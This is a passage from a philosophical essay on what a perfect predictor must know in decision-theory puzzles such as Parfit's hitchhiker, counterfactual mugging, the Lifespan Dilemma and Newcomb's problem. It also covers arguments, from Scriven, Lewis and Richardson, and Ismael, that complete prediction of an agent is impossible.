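The difficulty becomes worse if the driver is perfect. Suppose an agent never pays anyone. A perfect driver will never take this agent to town, but she leaves it in the desert because of what it would do in town. *Perfect Predictor*, a forum wiki entry created by Chris Leong, notes that it is unclear what she is predicting. The statement "this agent is in town, and the driver is perfect" contradicts the assumption that the agent never pays. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so one can prove both that the agent would refuse to pay in that situation and that it would pay.

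*Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* considers several ways to avoid the contradiction. One is to let the driver make a mistake very occasionally. For example, she might draw a number from 1 to 10,000, always give the agent a ride if the number is 1, and otherwise predict perfectly. If she draws 120, we can easily imagine that she had drawn 1 instead. The agent who never pays would then have arrived in town, so we can consistently ask what it would have done there.

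The essay objects that an agent might reasonably treat a perfect driver and a slightly imperfect one differently, paying a driver who is never wrong but cheating one who is wrong once in 10,000 times. If the perfect driver predicted this agent's behaviour by imagining herself to be slightly imperfect, she would wrongly conclude that the agent wouldn't pay, and would leave the agent to die.

Alternatively, the driver might predict whether the agent could coherently be in town at all. The essay describes this idea as too obscure to be useful. It is hard to see what it would mean for an agent to commit to not paying in an impossible situation, and all impossible situations seem to be alike, since everything follows from a contradiction.

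The essay itself proposes that the driver predicts how the agent would respond to an *input* that describes the situation. An agent can respond to such a description even if the situation is impossible. The essay splits the agent's thinking into two steps. First, a procedure takes the agent's observations, including the rules of the puzzle, and produces a label for the situation they describe. Then the agent's decision algorithm takes the label and produces an action. The label is only a number, so the algorithm can work with it even if the situation it stands for is impossible.

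In the essay's version of the hitchhiker, dying counts as a loss of 1,000,000 and paying as a loss of 50. An agent who always pays could arrive in town without contradiction, having observed the rules, then the desert, then the town. The driver works out how each agent would respond to these observations.

| Agent | Response to the description of being in town | What the driver does | Agent's payoff |
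|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays | Pay | Gives a ride | −50 |
| Never pays | Don't pay | Leaves it in the desert | −1,000,000 |

This gives the results we want, and it makes the second agent's refusal an ordinary fact about how that agent works. In the same way, a calculator would show 7 if someone pressed 3 + 4, even if nobody ever does. Updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses its responses to possible inputs without updating on what it has seen, already uses something very similar, as an update to the essay acknowledges. The revised rule for transparent boxes also fits the proposal, because under that rule the predictor forecasts how the agent would respond to seeing a full box.

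The proposal depends on describing the situation precisely enough. The essay concedes that different observations might lead to the same town, and that seemingly irrelevant details could change a forecast. For example, if an agent pays only when it arrives in the rain, the question "What would it do in town?" has no answer until the driver specifies the weather. The agent might also notice that the description doesn't fit what it knows about itself. It is debatable whether a driver who simulated the agent's response would have to tell the simulated agent something false. The essay answers that an agent who notices the mismatch can still respond, because its model of what is possible could be wrong.

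I think of no simpler way to make sense of the driver's forecast, and it shows what sort of knowledge she needs.

The driver must know how the agent is disposed to respond to an input it may never receive. Watching the agent's past behaviour won't show this directly, but a good enough model of its mind might.

### A request that may never come

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* may require Omega to predict a choice that the agent never faces. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 after tails. Omega is completely honest, and the agent hears about the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails.

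Paying now gains the agent nothing. But before the toss, an agent disposed to pay could expect:

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

An agent disposed to refuse could expect to gain nothing. Nesov asks whether giving up the $100 for a benefit that exists only in the other branch counts as winning.

If the coin lands heads, Omega has to know how the agent would have answered a request that Omega never made. This is logically easier than the case of the agent who never pays the driver, because the coin could have landed tails whatever the agent is like, so supposing that Omega made the request involves no contradiction. But the forecast is even harder to check. It affects the payoff only after heads, and the agent reveals its answer only after tails, so no single round tests a forecast that affected the payoff.

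Seeing the future wouldn't help Omega in counterfactual mugging either. A crystal ball that showed everything the agent will ever do would be ideal for Newcomb's problem, but after heads it would show an agent who is never asked for $100. Omega needs to know whether the agent would have paid if the coin had landed tails. A predictor that knew every truth about the agent would know this only if those truths include truths about what the agent would have done.

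An exchange in the comments on Nesov's post shows that we have to specify such truths carefully. One commenter invents "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega's request. Another replies that he would get this money only if No-mega predicted what he would do *knowing about No-mega*, because otherwise he would have no reason to refuse Omega. Whether he would pay Omega depends on whether he knows about No-mega, so a predictor has to settle what the agent would know before predicting what the agent would do.

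### Offers made in utility

None of these predictors needs to know the agent's utility function. It may help them forecast, but the payoffs are in dollars, rides and days of illness, and depend only on an intention or a choice.

This changes if the predictor has to fit the payoffs to the agent's wants. Neal assumes for convenience that utility rises in proportion to money, noting that one could otherwise adjust the sums to restore the ratios between the differences in utility. Whoever did this for the debtor who needs $1,000 tonight would have to know how much he values different sums, and would probably have to put much less than $1,000 in the clear box.

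A predictor might also promise to double your utility. This promise has no fixed meaning. Suppose the traveller who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam is offered double the utility of her trip to Bangkok. The three scales below represent her preferences equally well.

| Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff | Bangkok doubled | The result on the top row's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
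| 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 1.75 |
| −1 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

On the top two scales, Omega owes her a trip better than Cardiff, and the trip is better on the second scale than on the first. On the bottom scale, "doubling" gives her something worse than the trip to Bangkok she already had.

If we replace each utility *u* with *au* + *b*, doubling the traveller's utility on the new scale takes her to 2*u* + *b*/*a* on the old one. The result depends on *b*, which sets the zero point and which her preferences don't determine.

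Omega can avoid this by describing its offer using odds. Suppose it offers to exchange her certain trip to Bangkok for a coin toss between Amsterdam and some new trip. She will be indifferent if the new trip has utility 1.5 on the top scale, 7 on the middle one, and 0.5 on the bottom one. All three numbers represent the same trip, which is as far above Bangkok in utility as Bangkok is above Amsterdam. "A trip for which you would accept even odds of Amsterdam" therefore means the same thing on every scale.

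To make this offer, Omega must know how she weighs Bangkok against the alternatives and find a trip that is good enough. If Cardiff is already the best trip she could want, no trip meets the description.

### The Lifespan Dilemma

Yudkowsky's *The Lifespan Dilemma* consists of a long series of such offers. The agent starts with an 80 percent chance of living for 10^(10^10) years and a 20 percent chance of dying within the hour. For one penny, Omega will replace this with a 79.99992 percent chance of living for 10^(10^(10^10)) years. The trade lowers the probability of survival by one part in a million, and the new number of years is 10 raised to the power of the old one. Omega then repeats the offer again and again, free of charge.

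After roughly 2.3 billion acceptances, the agent has one chance in 10^1000 of an unimaginably long life, and will otherwise die within the hour. Omega now offers to restore the original gamble for another penny, and an agent that accepts ends up with the gamble it started with and two cents less.

Yudkowsky based the dilemma on an argument by Wei Dai against unbounded utility functions. Dai pointed out that an agent whose utility grew without limit as its life got longer would trade an 80 percent chance of a long life for a tiny chance of a sufficiently longer one. steven0461 and Yudkowsky explain in *Lifespan Dilemma* that this trade can seem clearly wrong even though each small step leading to it seems attractive.

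Omega makes its offers in years, so their meaning is clear. But the dilemma works only if the agent prefers every new offer to what it already has. Let dying within the hour have utility 0, let *p* be the current probability of survival, and ignore the penny. The agent accepts if:

0.999999 × *p* × u(longer life) > *p* × u(current life)

The probability *p* cancels out. At every step, the longer life must be better than the current one by slightly more than one part in a million, measured from the outcome of dying within the hour. That outcome is a fixed zero point, which the offer to double someone's utility lacked.

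Whether the agent keeps accepting depends on the shape of its utility function. Yudkowsky notes that even if utility rises only with the logarithm of lifespan, the first offer raises it from 10^10 to 10^(10^10), which is far more than enough. But consider three other agents:

- One thinks that no life, however long, could be more than 1,000 times as good as the life it was first offered. Each acceptance has to multiply its utility by about 1.000001, so it must refuse within about 6.9 million offers.
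- One values a life by the number of tens in the tower of exponents. Its utility is unbounded, but adding a ten to a tower of a million tens improves the life by only one part in a million, so it will stop accepting at about that point unless Omega offers something that grows faster.
- One would find such a life unbearable. A commenter imagines the agent asking whether it could kill itself if it got bored, and Omega adding drugs and changes to its brain to make the offer attractive.

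To guarantee in advance that the agent would accept every offer, Omega would need to know how the agent compares each lifespan with the next, but not the rest of its utility function. If Omega could simply make each offer and wait for the answer, it wouldn't need to know even this, and neither would anyone else able to deliver what was offered.

The agent who pays to undo the whole series is a harder case. It prefers each gamble to the one before and the original gamble to the last, so its preferences are circular. Like the traveller with circular preferences among cities, it has no utility function for Omega to know. Omega could still predict that this agent would pay two pennies.

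Yudkowsky points out that an agent who wants to avoid the outcome has to refuse some particular step. One commenter recommends refusing at an arbitrary point, arguing that our motivations don't make sense as a whole anyway. A predictor couldn't work out where this commenter would stop from his utilities alone. It would also have to know what makes him stop at one step rather than the next.

### The requirements compared

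| Puzzle | What the predictor must know | Does it need the utility function? |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One choice that the agent will actually make | No, unless it must fit the sums to the agent's wants |
| Toxin puzzle | Whether the agent has a certain intention at midnight | No |
| Transparent boxes, original rule | The agent's response to a full box and to an empty one; even this can't make it right about a contrarian | No |
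| Transparent boxes, revised rule | The agent's response to a full box, which it may never see | No |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Whether the agent would pay in town, where it arrives only if the driver expects payment | No |
| Counterfactual mugging | The agent's answer to a request that Omega may never make | No |
| An offer to double the agent's utility | Nothing would be enough until someone fixes a zero point | Yes, and a zero point as well |
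| Lifespan Dilemma | Which longer life the agent would accept at slightly worse odds, at every step | In part, if Omega must be sure of every acceptance in advance |

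## The view that omniscience is a harmless simplification

Most of these puzzles require the predictor to know only one of the agent's choices or dispositions. One can accept this and still call the predictor omniscient, much as a physics teacher calls a surface frictionless, on the grounds that the simplification shortens the working without changing the answer.

The calculations for Newcomb's problem support this. The table shows an EDT follower's expected payoffs as the predictor becomes less accurate, and how much each rule favours the option it recommends.

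| Predictor's accuracy | Opaque box only | Both boxes | EDT's margin for one box | CDT's margin for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 | $1,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 | $799,000 | $1,000 |
| 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 | $199,000 | $1,000 |
| 51% | $510,000 | $491,000 | $19,000 | $1,000 |

As the predictor's accuracy falls, EDT's margin in favor of taking one box shrinks but stays positive until accuracy reaches 50.05 percent, while CDT's margin in favor of taking both boxes doesn't change. Neal notes that the philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price defend taking one box by its better average return, using a predictor who is right 95 percent of the time. Their argument would work equally well at 51 percent. Assuming a perfect predictor also saves some time, because readers who hear that the predictor sometimes errs tend to look for ways to make it predict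 them wrongly.

People seem to take a fallible predictor seriously. In a 1992 experiment that Neal describes, the psychologists Shafir and Tversky told 40 subjects that a computer program had studied their earlier answers and predicted their next choice. They also told them that 92 percent of people who took only the second box had found the large prize in it, compared with 17 percent of those who took both. Given these odds, 65 percent of the subjects took only the second box. But the program didn't exist, and the prize was worth about a dollar, so the result is only weak evidence of what people would do for a million dollars.

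### Methods of prediction and readable programs

The expected utility calculations also don't include how the predictor works. An agent following EDT needs only the probability that the box is full given each choice, and one following CDT doesn't need even that. An agent should therefore treat a brain scanner, a god and a shrewd interviewer alike if it thinks that, for each choice it could make, all three are equally likely to predict it correctly.

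This holds only if the agent's evidence is the same in each case. Suppose the interviewer asks people what they will do and believes them. Her record may be excellent, because most people answer honestly. But an agent who knows her method and has told her "one box" knows that the opaque box is full, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking the two boxes. Neal makes a different exception for predictors who simulate the agent's thoughts, since the agent then can't tell whether it is the original or the simulation.

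Perfect prediction can have an ordinary explanation. Suppose the agent is a program a dozen lines long that reads the rules of the puzzle, compares two numbers and prints "one" or "both". A predictor with a copy of the code can run it on the same rules the night before and fill the boxes to match. If the program uses no random numbers and receives the same input the next day, the forecast will be right every time, and nothing has to travel back from the future. The predictor also has everything stored in the program, so knowledge inclusion is true in this case, and the predictor knows the agent's utility function if the code lists one.

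Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, expects such cases to become common as people delegate decisions to machines. He argues that if the machines know one another's code, a theory in which players foresee one another will describe them better than the usual theory, in which each player treats the others' strategies as fixed. The example proves that omniscience about a very simple agent is possible, but a person is far more complex than a dozen lines of code.

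### The omniscient player moves second

In *Superior Beings*, Brams uses game theory to give unambiguous meanings to attributes such as omniscience and omnipotence. In his games between people and a superior being, an omniscient player foresees the other player's move and replies to it, so it effectively moves second even if both players act at the same moment.

The game of Chicken shows how much omniscience matters. Two drivers, one of them the predictor, speed toward each other, and each can swerve or drive on. Each driver ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and the predictor's rank is listed first.

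| | The other driver swerves | The other driver drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Predictor drives on | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

The predictor does best to drive on if it foresees that the other driver will swerve, since 4 is better than 3, and to swerve if it foresees that she will drive on, since 2 is better than 1. The other driver knows that her opponent is omniscient, so she can work out that swerving would get her 2 and driving on would get her 4. She therefore drives on, and the predictor, foreseeing this, swerves and gets 2.

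Brams calls this the paradox of omniscience. The predictor does badly because the other driver knows it can predict her choice. If she didn't know, she might well swerve out of caution, since swerving guarantees her at least 2 and driving on guarantees only 1. If she did swerve, the predictor would drive on and get 4. The title of Gizmodo's *Why an omniscient foe will always lose a game of chicken* is therefore too strong.

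Omniscience is often no handicap. Game theorists count 78 different games in which two players have two moves each and rank all four outcomes, and *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* identifies six in which the paradox can occur. Omniscience can even help. *Game theory and omniscience* (2023) discusses players who each try to get the best outcome for the other and end up worse off, and points out that an omniscient player couldn't make this mistake.

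In Chicken, the driver facing the predictor must know its preferences, because otherwise she couldn't tell that it would rather swerve than crash. The predictor needn't know what she wants, because it foresees her move and responds according to its own preferences.

The second-mover model is much less harmless in Newcomb's problem. EDT and CDT disagree there because the predictor fills the boxes before the agent chooses, and modelling omniscience as moving second removes that feature. If the predictor moved second, taking one box would cause the predictor to put in the million, so a follower of CDT would take one box too.

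### When every player is a predictor

*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) goes further than Brams and makes every player a predictor. The players take turns in a finite game without chance events and can see every earlier move. They are rational and never indifferent between two outcomes. They also know one another's payoffs, and therefore how each player ranks the outcomes. All this is *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. The theory gives the players this knowledge at the start, so they never have to infer one another's preferences.

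The unusual assumption is that each player believes that if she were to choose differently, the earlier players would have foreseen it and acted accordingly. Fourny and colleagues call this "one-boxer rationality", after people who think this way about Newcomb's predictor. They insist that the belief is only a claim about what would have been true and involves no causal influence on the past.

Their simplest example is an exchange between Peter and Mary. Peter chooses first, and Mary chooses only if he agrees to trade.

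| What happens | Peter's payoff | Mary's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Peter refuses to trade | 0 | 0 |
| Peter trades and Mary cheats | −1 | 2 |
| Peter trades and Mary keeps her side | 1 | 1 |

The standard method works backwards from the last move. Mary would cheat, since 2 is better than 1. Peter foresees this and refuses, so both get 0.

Fourny and colleagues instead look for an outcome that could still happen if everyone knew about it in advance:

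1. Suppose everyone knows that Peter will trade and Mary will cheat. Peter would then refuse, since 0 is better than −1, and Mary would never have the chance to cheat. This prediction defeats itself, so cross the outcome out.
2. Peter now compares what is left. Refusing gives him 0, and the only remaining outcome of trading gives him 1, so he trades.
3. Mary keeps her side of the bargain, since that is the only outcome left.

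This final outcome is the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium. In a longer game, one repeats the steps at each move along the path. Fourny and colleagues prove that every game meeting their conditions has exactly one such equilibrium and that it is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other outcome would be better for one player without being worse for another.

Pareto optimality doesn't mean that everyone gains compared with the standard solution, as Fourny and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose we change the example only so that Mary gets 3 if Peter refuses to trade. By the standard method, Peter still refuses and Mary gets 3. In the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium, the three steps are the same as before, so Peter and Mary trade honestly and Mary gets 1. Compared with the standard solution, Peter gains 1 and Mary loses 2.

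Peter and Mary are in much the same position as the driver and the hitchhiker, and the equilibrium gives the result the hitchhiker would want. But perfect prediction alone doesn't produce that result. In the standard solution, Peter already knows what Mary wants and correctly foresees that she would cheat, so a complete scan of her mind wouldn't change the result. It changes only if Mary thinks that Peter's earlier move depends on what she does now, which is what followers of CDT deny about Newcomb's predictor.

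The simplification is harmless in one respect, because the theory doesn't need anyone to be omniscient. Fourny and colleagues remark that players need only believe that the others can read their minds. In a later paper, Fourny makes the same point about games in which everyone moves at once. He treats the players as "epistemically omniscient" but allows that their beliefs about one another's powers may be false.

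The later theory guarantees less, since a game may have no equilibrium of this kind. Finding one involves working out the payoff that each player can guarantee by picking a move, crossing out every outcome that gives some player less, and repeating with what remains. In Chicken, where one omniscient driver leads to a paradox, this procedure crosses out every outcome. Each driver can guarantee 2 by swerving, so the crash goes first. Driving on can then lead only to an outcome worth 4, so each driver seems able to guarantee 4, but no outcome gives 4 to both. If both drivers are omniscient, there is therefore no prediction that both could know and still carry out.

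### A good record on average

The main objection to treating a fallible predictor as a slightly worse omniscient one is that it may be accurate on average but not about a particular agent. Neal therefore adds to Newcomb's problem the condition that nothing the agent knows should change its estimate of the predictor's accuracy, whichever choice it makes. This includes what the agent knows about its upbringing, its opinion of its decision theory course, and how its deliberations are going.

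To see when this matters, let r₁ be the agent's probability that the predictor is right if it takes one box, and r₂ its probability that the predictor is right if it takes both. Neal's condition says that both equal the predictor's general accuracy R. The expected payoffs for a follower of EDT are:

- opaque box only: r₁ × $1,000,000
- both boxes: $1,000 + (1 − r₂) × $1,000,000

Under EDT, taking one box is better when r₁ + r₂ is greater than 1.001. If the agent's choice is no evidence about the forecast, the sum is 1, and EDT agrees with CDT.

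The philosophy student who faced Cassandra is in that position. She can work out that Cassandra forecast "both", so r₁ is close to 0 and r₂ is close to 1, and Cassandra's 99 percent record, though true, is of no use to her.

Making the contestant a newcomer who doesn't know how her fellow students choose may not fix the story. Neal's newcomer is a former military intelligence officer, who may think her background makes her unusual. Cassandra could be right about 99 percent of philosophy students yet have no skill in predicting former intelligence officers, so the contestant would again have little reason to apply Cassandra's record to herself.

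An agent that randomizes its choice can have the same problem. Suppose half of all agents take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the two groups apart, but can't foresee the outcome of the randomization, is right 80 percent of the time. An agent that has settled on 0.8 knows that the predictor must have forecast "one box". For this agent r₁ is 1 and r₂ is 0, even though the predictor's stated accuracy of 80 percent is correct.

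### Prediction by category

Neal thinks a predictor who sorts people into categories could meet his condition, or come close, with ordinary statistics. One of his examples has two groups.

| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 80% | 20% |
| Members who take one box | 5% | 55% |
| How often the predictor forecasts "one box" | 13.9% | 100% |

In the last row, the predictor forecasts "one box" for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9 percent of the larger group, and "both" for everyone else. The random forecasts are there because Neal wants the accuracy to be the same for both choices. Without them, the predictor would correctly predict 73.3 percent of the people who take one box and 89.4 percent of those who take both. With them, it correctly predicts 77.0 percent of each, which is the highest equal accuracy it can reach with these groups.

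To get its data, the predictor would have to deceive people, because their answers to a hypothetical question may differ from what they would do with real money in front of them. It would use faked evidence of its accuracy to persuade a sample of people that they face a real Newcomb problem. If it couldn't predict their choices as accurately as it claimed, it would try again on new people with a lower figure, until the claimed accuracy matched what it could achieve. This would be expensive and unethical, but possible with existing technology.

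What you should believe as a participant depends on what you know. If you don't know which group you belong to, r₁ and r₂ are both 0.77, and EDT favours taking one box by a wide margin. This ignorance is plausible if the groups depend on something like brain volume. If you know that you are in the larger group and know the predictor's method, the chance that your box is full is 13.9 percent whatever you do, so you can expect $139,000 from taking one box and $140,000 from taking both.

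Most people would fall somewhere in between. Neal takes a predictor who is right 70 percent of the time and works out how confident you should be that the predictor is right about you, if you know your group but have no idea how its members choose. If the two groups are the same size, the answer is still 70 percent. If they make up 80 and 20 percent of the population, it is about 72 percent for someone in the larger group and 63 percent for someone in the smaller one. He then adds facts that the predictor doesn't have, such as whether you have read Nozick's paper or developed a headache while thinking. For people whose private facts put them in a minority of 20 percent, the figure falls to about 56 percent.

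These departures violate Neal's condition as he states it, but they don't remove the conflict between EDT and CDT. In the most lopsided case he tabulates, r₁ is 0.769 and r₂ is 0.287. They still add up to 1.056, so a follower of EDT would expect $769,000 from one box and $714,000 from both. The objection succeeds only when an agent learns almost nothing new about the forecast from its choice.

Neal's examples assume simple prior beliefs, though, and he concedes that real people know a vast amount about themselves that could make the condition fail. You might think of what seems a clever and unusual argument for taking both boxes, and conclude that a predictor who relies on categories won't have anticipated it. The predictor can reduce this risk by keeping its categories secret or making them narrow. Extreme accuracy also helps, since it is harder to believe that you belong to a special 0.01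 percent of people than to a special 10 percent. An omniscient predictor removes the problem entirely, because it is right about everyone. Assuming omniscience therefore simplifies the arithmetic and also guarantees that the predictor's record applies to you.

### One box or two

Neal concludes that you should take both boxes when the predictor relies on categories. Your choice and the forecast are connected only through common causes, such as the upbringing or schooling you share with the people in the predictor's data. Taking both boxes leaves you $1,000 better off whatever those causes are, and he thinks this is true even when you don't know them.

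He supports this with an impersonal version of the problem. Suppose the predictor makes a single forecast for all the adults in Toronto, and fills everyone's opaque box if most of them would take one box. You know that either 80 percent or 20 percent would, and you think of yourself as typical. Taking one box is good evidence that most people would, so r₁ and r₂ are both 0.8 and EDT favours one box. But everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so those who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one.

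One-boxers usually reply that they end up with more money. This reply fails in the Toronto example but works in the example with two groups, where one-boxers leave with about $770,000 on average and two-boxers with about $231,000. The averages within each group look quite different.

| Average winnings | Take one box | Take both |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Smaller group | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
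| Everyone | about $770,000 | about $231,000 |

In each group, people who take both boxes get $1,000 more than people who take one. Those who take one box are richer overall because most of them belong to the smaller group, whose boxes are always full. Your choice doesn't move you from one group to the other.

Ahmed has an answer to arguments of this kind. The philosopher John Pollock imagined a predictor who relies on a gene, and a test that tells you which version you have. Pollock argued that you would take both boxes after either result, and so should take both without the test. According to Neal, Ahmed replies that the test changes the problem. Before it, your choice is evidence about what is in the box, and afterwards it isn't, so it can be rational to take one box before the test and both after it. Assuming that this change in the evidence doesn't matter would beg the question against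 EDT.

The reply is consistent, and the averages within each group don't refute it, because they depend on a fact the agent doesn't know. But the averages do show why one-boxers are richer in this example. A perfect predictor would have hidden the reason, because everyone with a full box would take only that box and everyone with an empty box would take both, so we couldn't compare one-boxers and two-boxers whose boxes had the same contents.

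## The view that complete knowledge of an agent is impossible

A perfect predictor makes Newcomb's problem easier to analyse, but several philosophers and physicists have argued that no such predictor could exist. This could mean at least three things:

- No predictor could predict everything. Whatever predictor we choose, it would get some fact about the world wrong.
- No predictor could predict every agent. Whatever predictor we choose, some possible agent would defeat it.
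- No predictor could predict this agent. A single agent would defeat every possible predictor.

The claim about a single agent is the strongest, because it implies the other two and they don't imply it. Even if every predictor fails on some agent, there may still be a predictor that succeeds for each agent. Newcomb's problem requires only a predictor for the agent who is about to choose, so a proof that nothing can predict everything might not rule it out.

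### An agent who wants to defy prediction

The philosopher Scriven argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) that nobody could predict certain people even with unlimited knowledge of them. These people, whom he calls *contrapredictive*, care more about surprising the predictor than about which option they get. Suppose an agent values one option at 10, another at 7, and surprising the predictor at more than 3. She would rather take the worse option unexpectedly than the better one as predicted.

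An agent in Newcomb's problem is contrapredictive, meaning she would defy either forecast, only if she values surprising the predictor at more than $1,000. If she discovered that the predictor had forecast "both", she could defy it only by leaving $1,000 behind. An agent who cared only about money would take both boxes, as predicted.

Such an agent could toss a coin, but with *n* options the predictor would still have one chance in *n* of being right. Scriven thinks she can do better by working out the prediction for herself and then doing something else. He assumes that she has all the predictor's information, including any laws and skills it relies on, and enough time and computing power to work out what follows from it. His proof is short:

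1. Suppose the information correctly implies that she will take one box.
2. The predictor works this out and forecasts "one".
3. She works it out too, and takes both boxes.
4. The information therefore didn't correctly imply that she would take one box. The same reasoning applies to "both".

If all the information is true, it cannot imply a false prediction, however much of it there is.

Scriven allows several exceptions. The predictor might succeed if the agent wrongly thinks she has all its data. It might also guess correctly, but then it would have no good reason to be confident. The proof also doesn't apply to a crystal ball that didn't rely on information. Scriven applies the argument to God too, who could know what we will do only by keeping that knowledge from us or by taking away our capacity to want to defy it.

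### Too little time for both

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that Scriven had overlooked how much computation the predictor and the agent each need. The predictor has to foresee the agent's calculation and the agent has to reproduce the predictor's, so the more work one does, the more the other has to do.

Simple numbers bring out the problem. Let *p* be the hours of computing available to the predictor and *a* the hours available to the agent, and suppose that each needs one hour more than the other has:

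- the predictor finishes only if *p* ≥ *a* + 1
- the agent finishes only if *a* ≥ *p* + 1

Together these would require *p* ≥ *p* + 2, which is impossible. If the predictor has ten hours and the agent has eight, the predictor finishes, but the agent runs out of time before she discovers the forecast, so she can't deliberately defy it. If the agent has ten hours and the predictor has eight, the agent has enough time but the predictor doesn't, and it has to guess.

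Scriven's argument requires that the predictor and the agent both have enough time. If the predictor runs out of time, its failure shows only that it was too slow. Lewis and Richardson call the hidden assumption that both can have enough time the Compatibility Premise, and see no reason to accept it. They consider giving the agent unlimited time, so that she can always wait until she has reproduced the forecast. But then the predictor can have unlimited time too, and unless the Compatibility Premise is true, both would calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson deny is possible even in principle.

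Lewis and Richardson's reply to Scriven is convincing. They concede that for any possible predictor there is some possible agent it can't predict, but they reject his further conclusion that there is some possible agent no predictor could predict. His argument therefore supports the claim that nothing could predict every agent, but it doesn't show that a particular agent is unpredictable.

### A machine that does the opposite

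In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) avoids the race by making the predictor reveal its forecast. She imagines a box with a red light and a green light that flashes red when someone enters the prediction "green" and green when someone enters "red". Anyone who can write a simple program could build one, and it would work in a *deterministic* universe, where the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later.

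The French mathematician Laplace wrote in 1814 that an intelligence that knew all the forces and positions in nature could foresee the whole future. Ismael asks what would happen if this intelligence had to tell the box what the box was going to do. More knowledge or a faster computer wouldn't help, because the box always receives the forecast before it acts.

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, express the difficulty as an equation. Let P be the prediction and A the action. A successful prediction requires P = A, but the box makes A = not-P, so P = not-P, which has no solution. If the predictor always prints "green" when it can't find an answer, everyone, including the predictor, can work out that the box will flash red. But the predictor still can't print "red", because the box would then flash green.

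A silent observer avoids this problem because her forecast doesn't affect what happens. She can foresee that the predictor will print "green" and that the box will then flash red. Rummens and Cuypers therefore distinguish prediction by an observer outside the universe from prediction by something inside it, and they think Scriven confused the two. The facts can determine what an agent will do even if nobody in her world can deduce it without making the deduction false.

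Ismael likewise thinks determinism survives, because it says that the *complete* state of the universe fixes the future, and nothing inside the universe can know that state. In Newton's physics, however many past events we list, there could be another body whose pull would change what happens next. The list fixes the future only if we add that nothing else exists, and no amount of observation could establish that. In relativity, what the box does one second from now could depend on something happening now up to 300,000 kilometres away, and no news of it could have reached the predictor.

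Her other reason is that the forecast is one of the causes of the box's behaviour. To predict the box, the predictor first has to predict its own forecast. When it does, it has to change the forecast, and so on without end.

The forecast's own effect matters much more than the missing information. Distant influences may rule out a perfect predictor of everything, but they will hardly ever change which light comes on. The box is a single agent that defeats every predictor that has to tell it the forecast, and so is the contrarian facing transparent boxes. But a predictor that could keep its forecast secret might find either of them quite easy to predict.

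### Hiding the forecast

In the standard version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor's forecast affects only what is inside an opaque box. If nothing about the forecast reaches the agent before she chooses, her choice doesn't depend on it, and P = A no longer leads to a contradiction. A contrary person who has no idea what the predictor expects must choose for some other reason, which the predictor may be able to foresee. Similarly, an engineer with a wiring diagram could tell us what Ismael's box does when nobody feeds anything into it.

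A predictor can reveal its forecast without announcing it. Scriven gives the example of an insurance agent who turns down a driver with a terrible record. The driver can infer that the insurer expects another accident, and may drive more carefully. Newcomb's predictor could also reveal its forecast by accident if it used an opaque box that was noticeably heavier when it held a million dollars.

Hiding the forecast also fails if the agent can recompute it. If she has a copy of the predictor's program and all its inputs, she can run the program herself. Rummens and Cuypers point out that A = not-P then holds without any message passing between the predictor and the agent, because the forecast and the agent's calculation both depend on the same earlier facts.

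Only an observer outside the universe would be completely safe from having a forecast defied. If such an observer's forecast, P*, equals whatever the agent does, she could defy it only by doing something other than what she does, which is impossible. Takács goes further and argues that an omniscient predictor can't exist even in a Platonic sense. But the contradiction arises only if the forecast affects the agent or she can work it out independently, and an outside observer's forecast needn't meet either condition.

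Newcomb's predictor can't have this complete protection, because it has to put money in a box. But it only needs this particular agent to be unable to discover the forecast in time, and few people could reproduce the reasoning of a being that had scanned their brain.

### Agents that can compute the forecast

Suppose the agent and the predictor are both programs that have each other's code and act on what they can prove. One uses Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. The other uses ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, which are stronger. ZFC can prove that PA is *sound*, meaning that whatever PA proves about numbers is true, but PA can't prove the same about ZFC.

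The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do. It fills the opaque box if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions would earn $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It performs the first action for which it finds such a proof, and takes both boxes if it finds none.

| Predictor searches | Agent searches | Agent's choice | Payoff |
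|---|---|---|---|
| All proofs in PA | Proofs in ZFC up to a large fixed length | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Proofs in ZFC up to a large fixed length | All proofs in PA | Both boxes | $1,000 |

In the first arrangement, the agent has stronger axioms but the predictor can search for longer. The agent reasons as follows:

1. My search has a limit, so it will eventually stop, and PA can prove what I do by going through my program step by step. If I take one box, PA proves that I do.
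2. PA is sound, so if PA proves that I take one box, I do.
3. The opaque box is therefore full if and only if I take one box.

If ZFC is consistent, the agent won't find a proof that it can get $1,001,000. But it finds a proof that taking one box earns $1,000,000, so it takes one box, and the predictor fills that box.

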